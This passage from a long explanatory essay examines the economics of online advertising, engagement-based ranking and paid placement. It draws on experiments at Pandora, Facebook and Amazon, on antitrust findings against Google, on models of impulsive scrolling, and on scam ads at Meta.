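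Even the full effect is small. Compared with the control group, people on the heaviest schedule heard about 38% more ads per hour and listened about 3% less, so they heard roughly a third more ads in total. Unless the price of an ad fell steeply, that would have been very profitable for Pandora. Listeners may be slightly less tolerant than these figures suggest, because the experiment changed ads only in the mobile apps, which accounted for about 80% of listening. But listeners would have to react much more strongly for the fear of losing them to make Pandora cut its ad load.

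Heavier advertising also led more people to buy Pandora's ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month. A platform that sells such a subscription can profit from annoying people with ads if enough of them subscribe instead of leaving. Goli and colleagues report from the later experiment that Pandora could raise its subscription profits by giving different listeners different ad loads, without reducing its total advertising profit, though this might leave listeners worse off.

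Search ads can make people use a search engine more. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million American users. Those users then used the search engine less. The drop was larger among people who also used other search engines, which suggests they were searching elsewhere. Newer websites are more likely to advertise, and the newest tenth of sites lost about 10% of their traffic when ads became less prominent. Search ads may therefore help people find sites that the organic ranking still places too low.

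A plausible reason for the difference from Pandora is that an ad between two songs interrupts what the listener wanted, whereas a search ad responds to something the user has just typed. But the search experiment reduced the ad load by only about 17%, so it doesn't show whether people would welcome twice as many ads. It also doesn't show whether they bought from the right sellers.

Self-restraint also works badly when several companies share the same users. Someone who goes from a social network to a news site sees ads on both, and may visit neither if there are too many. *Double Marginalization and Misplacement in Online Advertising* (White, Jain and colleagues, 2023) models this situation, with each company ignoring the visitors its ads drive away from the others. If one platform and one news site are equally annoying, annoyance rises with the square of the ad load, and users' interest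 in the content is spread evenly, each company carries about 22% more ads than would maximise their combined revenue. Half of the potential users then stay away, instead of a third. Both companies would earn more if they could agree to show fewer ads. Adding more sites to the model increases the total annoyance.

### Facebook without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned a small share of new accounts to a group that sees almost no ads. By 2022 the group made up 0.5% of all users, and some of its members had been in it for nine years. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used this experiment to test whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users.

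For their 2024 working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries and offered each person a single randomly chosen sum, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to stop using Facebook for a month. They carried out a random 2% of the choices for real money, so people had a reason to answer truthfully. The median person without ads wanted $31.95 to give up Facebook, and the median person with ads wanted $31.04. The 91-cent difference wasn't statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of ads ran from a loss of $3.06 to a gain of $1.25.

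Either most people don't mind the ads much, or the useful ones make up for the annoying ones. The interval still includes a loss of up to about $37 a year for a typical user. People with ads also spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people without them, even though both groups valued it about equally. This would suggest substantial harm if time spent were a good measure of welfare, but people may have left the site to look at something they saw in an ad.

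This is the strongest direct evidence that ordinary advertising does users little harm, but four of the seven researchers were Meta employees when the working paper came out. The design also has gaps. The survey could reach only people who still used Facebook, so if ads had driven away those who disliked them most, it would overstate how content users were. The comparison leaves out effects off the site. Someone who buys an overpriced kettle because of an ad loses money but may not think any less of Facebook. If advertising raises prices across a whole market, both groups pay them, so comparing the groups would miss the increase.

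The experiment compared the usual ad load with almost none, so it can't show what would happen if Facebook doubled its ad load. It also didn't vary how much personal data was used to target the ads.

### The findings against Google

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text advertising. One of his findings bears on whether the fear of losing users deters a platform from making its results worse. Mehta found that a 2020 Google study showed the company could make search significantly worse without losing search revenue.

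This is consistent with the mobile experiments, in which lower quality did cost Google money, because those experiments were about the quality of ads. When ads get worse, people click on fewer of them, and Google loses revenue even if everyone stays. Worse organic results can make the ads more attractive by comparison, so Google has little to lose if few people leave. Self-interest therefore protects users better from bad ads than from neglect of the organic results. Janssen and colleagues' platform behaves the same way when users have no better alternative.

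According to the slides in the US Department of Justice's *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, Mehta also concluded that Google had "profitably raised prices substantially above the competitive level" for text ads. He found that Google had made the product worse for advertisers by telling them less about the searches that triggered their ads and by no longer letting them opt out of keyword matching.

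An auction doesn't prevent this, because the platform sets the rules. One of the methods in evidence, which Google called "squashing", raised the scores of ads with lower predicted click rates so that the winner would pay more. In the example above, suppose the platform treats the runner-up's click rate as 5.5% instead of 5%. The runner-up's score rises from 0.10 to 0.11, and the winner pays about $0.92 a click instead of $0.83. The user sees the same ad, and can be harmed only if the seller later raises its prices to cover the cost.

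Google disputes the ruling. Its vice president for regulatory affairs argues in *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026) that people use Google "because they want to, not because they're forced to", and cites testimony from Apple and Mozilla that they feature Google because its search is the best. But people could well prefer Google to every alternative and still get worse results than a more competitive market would give them. A large lead in quality would itself explain how Google could let quality slip without losing users.

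In September 2025 Mehta ordered remedies that did not require Google to sell its Chrome browser. They took effect on February 3, 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed notice of their own appeal the same day, as Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports. Google may no longer sign exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, but it can still pay Apple to offer it as an option on the iPhone. Google must also share data with competitors, though MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that this had not begun because nobody had settled which companies would qualify or on what terms. The appeals court had not scheduled oral argument by October 21, when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the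 United States* (2026), so the trial court's 2024 findings are still under appeal.

### The allegations against Amazon

The US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023. They allege that Amazon knowingly filled its search results with irrelevant ads, which the company called "defects". They also allege that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives to accept more of these ads because the ad revenue exceeded the sales Amazon lost by making its shop harder to use.

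If that is true, Amazon ran the same kind of experiment and calculation as Google did for its mobile ads, and got the opposite answer. When a customer gives up on finding a kettle, the shop loses only its commission, while the customer loses whatever the right kettle would have been worth to them, plus the time spent scrolling. If the commission on a $40 kettle is $6 and the shop can collect $7 in advertising for each sale it drives away, it gains a dollar by letting the sale go. The shop's self-interest limits the number of bad ads, but that limit doesn't account for most of what the customer loses.

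Janssen and colleagues see their result about shuffled organic listings as support for the FTC's suit, but their model doesn't fully match the complaint. In the model, the sponsored product is the best one on the page and the organic results are the problem, while the FTC alleges that the ads themselves were irrelevant. Audits of Amazon's results can help distinguish between these two problems.

Amazon denies breaking the law. As of 2025, the court had scheduled the trial for February 2027, so the FTC had yet to prove its account of the company's reasoning.

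## The case that pursuing engagement matters more than paid placement

Nobody pays for the position of most items in a social feed. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recorded what 1,810 American Facebook users saw and found that ads made up about 13% of the main feed. Some critics of recommender systems worry more about the unpaid items. Facebook ranks these by predicted engagement, and people engage on impulse as well as out of considered interest.

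This argument fits feeds and video apps better than shops. A single bad ranking can cost a shopper $5 or more if they buy the wrong kettle, whereas someone scrolling through a feed loses very little on each item but sees thousands of them.

### How advertising revenue depends on engagement

A feed's advertising income is roughly

revenue = users × items viewed per user × ad load × price per ad

Suppose a user views 200 items a day, one in eight is an ad, and each ad brings in 1 cent. The platform earns 25 cents a day. If it gets better at predicting what will hold the user's attention, and the user views 220 items as a result, it earns 27.5 cents with the same share of ads.

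Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, describes its business in much the same way. In its *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Meta told investors that its revenue depends on delivering "engaging experiences" and "monetizing that engagement over time". Ads brought in $50.1 billion of that quarter's $51.2 billion in revenue. Changes to the recommender systems had raised time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, Meta's rival to X, by 10%. A year later, Meta (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $64.6 billion.

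The number of ads affects how long people stay much less than the choice of unpaid items does. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues gave some participants a browser extension that hid 82% of the ads, and over six weeks their active time on Facebook rose by only 6%. A platform trying to increase the time people spend on it therefore has more to gain from changing the unpaid items than from cutting ads.

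None of this shows that users are worse off. Meta says it now recommends more relevant content, and people may be staying longer because they like the recommendations more. But a company could sincerely believe this and be wrong.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

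Their model leaves out profit. The platform wants its users to be happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. Each user has two selves, one impulsive and one reflective. If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how much the impulsive self will scroll. Only the reflective self's benefit counts as the user's welfare.

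Four numbers determine what happens in a session:

- v is the value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have got from doing something else instead of viewing the item.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.

At first the reflective self is interested. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. Once the reflective self has had enough, the impulsive self may carry on, for an average of p/(1 − p) further items. The user gets nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the two parts together gives

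items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Raising p therefore makes the session longer and the user worse off. For example, if W is 1, v is 3 and q is 0.8, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Above about 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

The platform sees only session length, the middle column. As it tries more moreish content, sessions grow from 5 items to 14, and it concludes that users are getting happier. But once moreishness rises just above 0.91, a visit is no longer worth making, and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues liken this to heavy users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts.

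But sessions can also get longer for good reasons. If the platform keeps p at zero and finds content that raises q to about 0.89, the user again views nine items, but the net benefit is 18 instead of 6. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two cases apart.

A little moreishness can even help users if the items that hook them are also the ones they enjoy most. Suppose v rises steadily from 3 when p is 0 to 4 when p is 1. The user's benefit then peaks at about 11.5, when p is around 0.55. Sessions keep getting longer until p is around 0.94, by which point the benefit has gone.

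Content can also waste people's time without hooking them, for example when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. If p is 0, q is 0.9 and v is 1.5, the user watches ten items for a benefit of 5, compared with five items for a benefit of 10 in the first row of the table. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever one kind of content produces more engagement and another produces more welfare, the more engaging kind must either be more moreish or have both a longer span and a lower value. If little of the content is moreish and all of it has similar value, ranking by engagement is close to the best a platform can do for its users.

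A platform could find out which kind of content it has by asking people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If p were 0.5 in the example, satisfaction would rise with session length, because a long session usually means the reflective self stayed interested. If p were 0.9, satisfaction would fall once sessions passed a certain length.

In the model, the app makes users worse off only compared with a better ranking, not compared with having no app, because the reflective self correctly predicts the value of a visit and stays away if that value is negative. Real people may misjudge the value of their visits, which is one reason economists have run experiments that pay people to deactivate their accounts.

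### Learning tastes or changing them

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that tastes stay fixed. Suppose a new user clicks equally on cooking and politics, and six months later clicks on almost nothing but politics. The recommender may have discovered a preference the user had all along, the user may have changed for other reasons, such as an election, or months of political posts may have produced the interest. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that these explanations are hard to tell apart when the system keeps learning from behaviour it has influenced.

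The same paper notes that a recommender can improve its predictions by making its users more predictable. Someone who reacts to every post about one politician is easier to predict than someone with broad interests. Ordinary training can therefore produce a system that scores well by narrowing people's tastes, even if no engineer intended it.

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, looked for this effect with simulated users. Each user first scored every document before seeing any recommendations, to record its original tastes. The researchers then trained several kinds of recommender and let them interact with the users. Recommenders that got more clicks tended to get a smaller share of those clicks on documents the users had originally favoured.

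Some of the recommenders scored each document separately, while others took account of the whole list. The second kind got extra clicks by exploiting comparisons, since people are more likely to choose an item when they have just seen a similar but worse one. Recommenders that responded to a user's recent behaviour changed the user's tastes more. Manipulation also tended to get worse when the training data came from a recommender that was already manipulative.

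These results show that a recommender can learn to exploit biases in simulated users through ordinary training, but they don't show how strong the effect is in real people. A drop in the share of clicks that go to favourites also isn't always a loss. A user who goes from 10 clicks with 6 on favourites to 16 clicks with 8 on favourites has found two more things they like.

People may also be glad that their tastes changed. Few would object to a music service that slowly got them interested in jazz. To tell this from manipulation, a platform would need to know something about users' meta-preferences, meaning what they want to want, and clicks are poor evidence of that.

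### The case for trusting behaviour

Defenders of engagement ranking reply that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than survey answers, because it requires them to give something up. Someone who asks for more documentaries and then spends two hours watching a baking contest has given up time only for the contest.

People also give answers that make them look good. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) describes a study that tried to reduce this problem by having young adults choose news for invented characters. The researchers acknowledge that this may have made the answers less reflective of how participants would think about their own feeds.

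Privacy is an example of people saying one thing and doing another. Many people say they dislike targeted ads, but when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced some participants' ads with ones Facebook had chosen for other people, those participants eventually spent 13% less time on Facebook. After six weeks of the change, they wanted about as much money to give up Facebook as the control group did.

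Some of what looks like manipulation may be the user's deliberate choice. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes the common theory that YouTube's recommendations led people to extremist channels. Later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Similarly, a feed may show someone angry posts because they want them and have no setting for requesting them.

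It is also debatable whether people's judgments on reflection should settle what is good for them. Someone who watches silly videos after a night shift and says the next day that they should have read a book may be undervaluing the rest they got. A platform that ranked by such regrets would serve that person's aspirations at the expense of their need for rest.

People come back to what they value. Netflix's *What We Watched the Second Half of 2024* (2025) calls time spent "our best proxy for member joy", because people who watch more stay subscribed longer and recommend the service more often.

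The time people spend on something is good evidence that they want it only if they considered whether it was worth their time. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) contrasts revealed preferences with considered ones, which are the choices people would make with adequate information, better options and enough self-control. Choosing a film on a Friday evening comes fairly close to a considered choice, but watching a clip that started by itself does not.

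Return visits are better evidence of user welfare than minutes spent, because people have more chance to reflect before opening an app than in the middle of a session. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) presents a model in which addictive content can lengthen sessions while reducing the number of new ones, so a company that tracks both could notice some of the damage. But a return visit shows only that the user finds visiting better than the alternatives. When p is 0.8 in the table above, the user keeps returning and gets a benefit of 6, though the same platform could have provided 10.

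Survey answers have their own biases, but they can reveal this kind of shortfall. The researchers who ran the news study argue that the answers people give after time to reflect are still closer to their real preferences than their behaviour is. Milli and colleagues found in an audit of Twitter that users did not prefer the political tweets its algorithm chose. It is sensible to treat clicks and surveys as two flawed measurements and to look most closely where they disagree.

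### Whether advertising is the cause

Replacing ads with subscriptions might change little if people overuse apps because platforms misread their behaviour, but it might change a lot if platforms encourage overuse because each extra hour brings in more advertising revenue.

*Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) makes a formal case against advertising. In its model, ads inform people about whether a product suits them, but sometimes make an unsuitable product look good. Naive users, unlike sophisticated ones, don't allow for this enough.

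Suppose a product suits 20 people in 100, and its ad convinces all of them along with 24 of the other 80. A sophisticated user who finds the ad convincing knows the chance of a good match is 20 in 44, or about 45%. A naive user, who thinks convincing ads never mislead, is certain of a good match and buys too much. The platform responds by showing a lot of ads, which attracts naive users and drives sophisticated ones away. The seller raises its price because demand has risen, so sophisticated users pay more too. Both groups end up worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

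If the platform can offer several plans, it sells sophisticated users a subscription and keeps naive users on an ad-heavy plan. Competition doesn't reliably solve the problem, partly because ads make identical products seem different, which lets sellers charge more for them.

However, each user in this model spends a fixed amount of time on the platform, and the platform only decides how much of that time goes to ads. The harm comes from misleading ads and higher prices. The model therefore supports the case against paid influence more than the case against engagement ranking.

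*Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026) models a platform that invests less in the quality of its unpaid content when advertising becomes more profitable. In *Addictive Platforms*, Ichihashi and Kim (2021) model platforms that choose how addictive to be. A more addictive service is less worth joining but harder to stop using. Platforms choose to be less addictive when they can charge users. When attention is scarce, competition can leave users worse off, because each platform becomes more addictive to take time away from the others.

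Adding money to the two-selves example shows why charging users could help. The reflective self decides whether to subscribe, and would pay up to 10 per session when p is 0 but only 1 when p is 0.9. A platform that is funded by subscriptions and knows this earns the most when p is 0. A platform that earns a fixed amount from ads for each item viewed earns the most when p is just below 0.91, where sessions are about three times as long.

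But a platform that charges the full 10 leaves the user with nothing, whereas a free one that stops at a p of 0.8 leaves them with 6. Ichihashi and Kim also find that consumers may be better off with free services, even though these are more addictive. In a simulation by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, users get less out of a subscription-only Facebook than the present one, because they are far more sensitive to prices than to ads. The simulation holds content quality constant, though, and the critics' main complaint is that advertising makes the content worse. It also leaves out any effect of ads on product prices.

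Whether ads in AI assistants help or harm users may depend on how much they degrade the assistant's answers. In the model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), advertising can make users generally better off if it degrades the answers only slightly. If it degrades them badly, the users who care most about quality can end up worse off, even when everyone gets the best version available.

### Services that charge a subscription

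Netflix had no advertising for most of its history and added a cheaper plan with ads in 2022. It pursues viewing time anyway. In the *Greg Peters Keynote* (2024), Netflix's co-chief executive said that success in streaming "starts with engagement" because subscribers who watch more are more likely to stay.

A subscription service has its own reason to rank by engagement, because keeping subscribers can be worth a lot. If a service charges $10 a month and 5% of its subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and pays $200. If heavier viewing reduced cancellations to 4%, the average stay would be 25 months, and the service would earn another $50 per subscriber on average. The service also can't observe what each subscriber would be willing to pay, and most people cancel only once, so it needs another measure to guide daily decisions. Viewing time is the obvious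 candidate, but it misleads the service in the same way as it misleads the host with the chips.

Ad-funded platforms and subscription services still have different incentives. An hour that the viewer regrets earns an ad-funded platform as much as any other hour, but it helps a subscription service only if it makes the viewer less likely to cancel. Netflix wrote in its *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that "not all hours are created equal" and that it also tracks an internal measure of quality. One would expect this from a business that has to persuade people to renew, although many ad-funded platforms survey their users too. The letter also doesn't show whether Netflix subscribers watch more than they would like.

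Advertising can't be the only reason platforms rank by engagement, because Netflix does it too and earns most of its revenue from subscriptions. Advertising probably makes the problem worse, because platforms earn money from time that people regret spending. But a social network that dropped its ads and charged $5 a month would still have to decide which post to show next, and most of its evidence would still be clicks and time spent.

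## What paid placement does to results in shops, search and feeds

In about 85% of Amazon searches, at least one sponsored result appears above the first organic one, so a shopper who picks the top kettle is usually picking one whose seller paid for that position. If auctions work as their defenders say, that kettle should be about as good a buy as the organic one it pushed down. Researchers have tested this with audits, which compare the products on a page, and with experiments, which change the page for some users and record what they do. Sponsored results tend to be worse than organic ones where the platform already ranks well, and are sometimes better where it has little information about the items.

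### Sponsored products on Amazon

The 85% figure comes from *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), in which Dash, Ghosh and colleagues ran 4,800 searches on Amazon's American, Indian, German and French sites. They used private browser windows to limit the influence of shopping history. Nearly 30% of the results were ads.

The researchers measured relevance by following the organic list as far as Amazon would show it and noting where each advertised product appeared. This comes close to a test for adversarial ranking, because it compares the paid order with Amazon's own unpaid one. The table covers only the ads above the first organic result, for 50 popular queries repeated in four different weeks. The price and rating rows compare those ads with the same number of top organic results.

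| | United States | India | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads for products missing from the first three organic pages | 65% | 44% | 48% | 53% |
| Searches where the advertised products cost more on average | 71% | 77% | 81% | 74% |
| Searches where they cost at least 50% more | 45% | 42% | 57% | 36% |
| Searches where they had lower average ratings | 44% | 47% | 57% | 60% |

The third row is lower than the figures in the paper, which says the ads were at least 50% more expensive in over half of cases. Those figures only make sense as shares of the searches where the ads cost more. For the United States, for example, the paper gives 81% for a gap of at least 20%, although the ads were more expensive in only 71% of searches. As a share of all searches with an ad on top, the figure for a gap of at least 50% is about 45% for the four countries together. The paper's abstract also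 describes the top ads as mostly of poorer quality, which the ratings support in Germany and France but not in the United States or India.

A good new product may rank low in Amazon's organic results because the ranking depends on earlier clicks and purchases. Amazon presents ads as a way for such products to get noticed. But 57% of the top American ads were for products with at least 1,000 ratings, while the median product in the American results had 57 ratings. Many of the advertised products had already had plenty of chances to win shoppers over.

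Yu, who collected more than a million Amazon search pages in 2022, found that ads give more visibility to less established products. The two findings are compatible because Yu compared ads with organic results in similar places on the same page. An advertised kettle can have far more ratings than most kettles on the site but fewer than the bestseller next to it.

In Yu's data, the top sponsored products cost 16% more than their organic counterparts. This gap could reflect better quality or larger packs, so Yu used shoppers' purchases to estimate how much they valued each product. Sponsored products were still worth less to them, on average, than organic products in similar places. The sponsored products often cost less to supply, but the advertising fees exceeded those savings.

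### Removing or moving the ads

One online marketplace blocked all sponsored listings for 3% of its visitors. Moshary (2025), in *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, found that the ads took sales from organic listings and reduced the total number of purchases. Hui and Liu (2022), in *Quality Certificates Alleviate Consumer Aversion to Sponsored Search Advertising*, identify the marketplace as eBay and report that visitors spent more without the ads.

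Although the ads reduced sales, they were profitable because they brought in more than the marketplace lost in commissions. The US Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon knowingly made the same trade-off, which this randomised experiment found at another company. The lost sales didn't necessarily harm shoppers, who may have bought the product elsewhere or decided they didn't need it. But if the ads had been better matches than the listings they displaced, one would expect purchases to have increased.

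Shoppers on eBay also seem wary of ads. In March 2020 a technical fault on its Australian site removed a badge that marked listings from reliable sellers. For listings that had carried the badge, Hui and Liu compared purchases per thousand views with the day before the fault. The rate fell by 14 percentage points more for ads than for organic listings. Such wariness protects people from some bad ads but also makes them pass over some good ones.

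On Flipkart, a large Indian marketplace, ads for clothes and shoes got more clicks and purchases than the organic listings they displaced, while electronics ads did worse, according to Columbia Business School. Kinshuk Jerath, who teaches there, ran the experiment with Vibhanshu Abhishek and Siddhartha Sharma. They randomly divided about 1.2 million users of Flipkart's app into three groups for eight days. Each group saw ads in different positions, so they could compare an ad in second place with the organic listing that other users saw there.

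The likely reason is that Flipkart can read a television's screen size and resolution from its listing, so the best televisions already rank well and their makers have little need to advertise. A dress seller may know something Flipkart doesn't, such as that a celebrity wore the dress yesterday. In electronics, the organic listings around an ad gained sales, which suggests that many shoppers skipped the ad. Hui and Liu describe the overall effect on sales as zero. Eight days is too short to show whether people would eventually tire of the extra ads, which made up as much as 26% of the results.

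These experiments did not change commissions. In Yu's model of Amazon, removing ads raises consumer surplus, the benefit consumers get minus what they pay, by 12.6% if the commission stays at its present level, usually 15% or 17%. Part of the gain comes from better products and part from lower prices. But in the model, Amazon then raises its commission by 4.7 percentage points, which leaves consumers 4.3% worse off than with ads.

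Even then, consumers gain in nearly 40% of the product markets Yu studied, mostly those where the organic ranking is accurate. Consumers would also be better off if Amazon showed fewer ads than if it kept the current number or removed them all. The model leaves out the relevance scores Amazon uses in its auctions, which may make the ads look worse than they are.

Even without ads, a shop might be reluctant to put its users first. Choi and Mela estimated what would happen if a Korean marketplace for handmade goods ranked items by their value to buyers. Buyers would benefit, but the marketplace's revenue would fall by 53% and the sellers' by 49%, according to MSI's *Research Recap*. The buyers were sensitive to price, and the additional sales wouldn't make up for the lost revenue.

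### Search engines and targeted ads

In the search-engine experiment that Sahni and Zhang analysed, people used the engine less once its ads became less prominent, which is also evidence in favour of ads. However, people can like a search page and still overpay at a shop they found through it.

In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022) studied the products offered in display ads that were targeted with user data and shown on ordinary websites. For each participant, they compared products from the participant's own ads with competing products from search results, and with random products from ads that other participants had received. In the first of their two studies, which had 489 participants, the researchers recorded an ad when the participant clicked on it, according to Digital Content Next's *Is behavioral advertising good for consumers*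 (2023). Those ads were therefore probably more appealing than average.

The second study covered 493 participants and 2,370 products. Jiang reports in *Discussion: Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* that prices averaged 25% more in the ads than in the search results, and that the ads were more likely to come from sellers with an F rating. Participants were more interested in the targeted products than in the random ones, but mainly because some had already searched for the targeted product, and an ad for something a person has already looked up doesn't save them much searching.

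Overall, the targeted ads offered better deals than random products but worse deals than products found by searching. The comparison with search may be slightly unfair to advertising, since people can only search for things they have thought of. The study also relied on what people said they would buy.

### Hotel rankings that follow the booking site's income

Hotels can buy a better position on a booking site without placing an ad. *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection* (Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger, 2018) describes programmes at Booking.com and Expedia that give hotels more visibility for a higher commission. The usual rate was 10% to 15% of the room price, and the extra visibility could cost another 10% to 15%. Expedia also told hotels that their commission rate affected their place in its "Recommended" list. By contrast, in Ursu's account,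 based on data from 2012 and 2013, hotels could bid only for the reserved slots.

Hunold and colleagues studied a less visible influence on rankings, the prices a hotel charges elsewhere. They followed more than 18,000 hotels in 250 cities on two booking sites from July 2016 to January 2017. A hotel tended to appear lower in a site's list when it offered the same room for less on its own website or on the rival booking site. The pattern was stronger for price gaps of around 10% or more.

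A site can produce this pattern without deliberately punishing anyone. Suppose hotels A and B each charge $100 on a booking site that takes a 15% commission, and A charges $90 on its own website. Of every 100 people who see both, 10 want to book A and 8 want to book B. Four of the 10 book on A's website to save $10, so the booking site earns $90 from A and $120 from B. If it ranks by expected commission, it puts B first, even though more people want A and can book it for less elsewhere.

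Hotels that understand this have a reason to raise the prices on their own websites, and if they do, people who never use the booking site pay more too. Booking sites used to get a similar result through contract clauses that barred hotels from charging less elsewhere. Several European countries have restricted or banned these clauses, and Booking.com promised competition authorities that it would not tie its ranking directly to whether hotels complied. Ranking by expected bookings can have some of the same effect without breaking that promise.

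Hunold and colleagues compared each hotel with itself over time and accounted for paid boosts, so their estimate doesn't measure what a higher commission buys. Prices weren't assigned at random, so something else could have changed a hotel's price and position at the same time. To look for signs that position was affecting prices, the researchers checked whether a hotel's current position was related to its later price gaps, and found no systematic pattern. They didn't measure how much users lost.

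### The cost of ranking for profit

In *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021) estimated users' losses from an experiment on a telecommunications company's film-rental service. For half a year, they randomly varied the prices of recommended films and their positions on the television screens of more than 600,000 households. People were less sensitive to the prices of films further to the left, where they tended to look first.

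This gives the company a reason to charge more for prominent films. Suppose a film costs it $2 per rental. If each 1% rise in price reduces rentals by 3% in an ordinary slot and by 2% in a prominent one, the most profitable price in the researchers' model is $3 in the ordinary slot and $4 in the prominent one. The company would like to give the prominent slot to whichever film would add the most to its profit there, which may not be the film that viewers would benefit most from noticing.

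Zhang and colleagues then simulated different rankings of films. Ranking for profit gave households 8.4% less benefit, net of what they paid, than the ranking that was best for them. For some sets of films the loss reached 28.7%. But households did no worse with the profit ranking than with several common kinds of recommender, so a system that predicts people's preferences poorly can leave them as badly off as one that ranks for profit.

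No film studio paid for a slot in this experiment, so the loss came from the company's own margins. The effect of position on price sensitivity also faded over time, which suggests that people learned to give less weight to films ranked higher than they deserved.

### Spotify's Discovery Mode

In November 2020 Spotify announced Discovery Mode, which lets artists and record labels pay for promotion by accepting lower royalties. They choose the songs and pay nothing upfront. Spotify then gives those songs extra weight in features that pick music for the listener, such as Radio and Autoplay, and keeps 30% of the recording royalties from those plays. Plays elsewhere on Spotify earn the full rate.

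A label that keeps 70% of the royalty needs about 43% more plays in those features to break even. It can get them only if Spotify plays its songs instead of others. If every label joined and every song got the same boost, the ranking would return to what it was, and listeners would hear the same songs as before. The labels would earn 30% less from those plays, and musicians would bear the whole cost. Jerrold Nadler and Hank Johnson, two senior Democrats in the US House of Representatives, raised the risk of such a "race to the bottom" in a 2021 letter to Spotify.

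Listeners are at more risk when only some labels join. Spotify says it doesn't guarantee plays and will recommend a song less if people don't respond to it. This limits the damage, much as click rates do in an ad auction. A person who hears a slightly worse song loses little and can skip it, though someone who leaves Autoplay on in the background may not bother. Spotify could easily measure the effect by switching Discovery Mode off for a random group and comparing how often they skip, save and replay songs with how often other listeners do.

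In November 2025 a subscriber filed a proposed class action in New York, calling Spotify's Discovery Mode a modern form of payola, the old practice of paying radio stations to play records. The subscriber argues that Spotify misled people who believed its recommendations reflected only their tastes. Spotify dismissed the claims as nonsense.

### Scam advertising at Meta

Users can lose much more to a scam ad than by buying the worse of two similar products. In late 2024, Meta estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, according to internal documents reported by Reuters in November 2025. Another document put the number of "higher risk" scam ads that users saw at 15 billion a day.

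According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspicious advertisers more as a deterrent. If the system's estimates are accurate, 90 out of 100 advertisers it rates as 90% likely to be fraudulent are fraudsters, and they can keep advertising if they pay the higher price. Reuters also reported that people who clicked on scam ads were likely to see more of them, because Meta's system selects ads based on users' interests.

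This fits the definition of adversarial ranking better than anything in the shop studies. Amazon's organic list reflects what people tend to buy, so a product far down it may still be good. A high estimated probability of fraud, however, is direct evidence that the user would be better off seeing something else, or nothing. The higher price makes scams less profitable, but Meta also earns more from each one that gets through.

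Meta said that the documents gave a selective picture and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads. It also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. In the documents, Meta aimed to lower the share of revenue from such ads to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 6% by the end of 2026. If it has reached the 6% target, they would still account for about $3.9 billion of the $64.6 billion in revenue it reported for the third quarter of 2026. The US Virgin Islands sued Meta over scam ads in December 2025.

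Victims' losses could be much larger or smaller than the revenue from scams. The Facebook experiment that compared people with and without ads would probably miss these losses, because it looked at how much the median user valued the site. If one user in a thousand loses $2,000 a year to a scam, the average loss is $2 per user, but the median user loses nothing.

### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they compare ads with different alternatives. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues found that the same targeted ads did better than random products but worse than search results. Studies of shops usually compare ads with the organic list, but Janssen and colleagues show that a platform may have an incentive to muddle that list to make its ads look better. An ad may therefore outperform the organic result it displaced because the ad is good or because the platform neglected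 its organic ranking.

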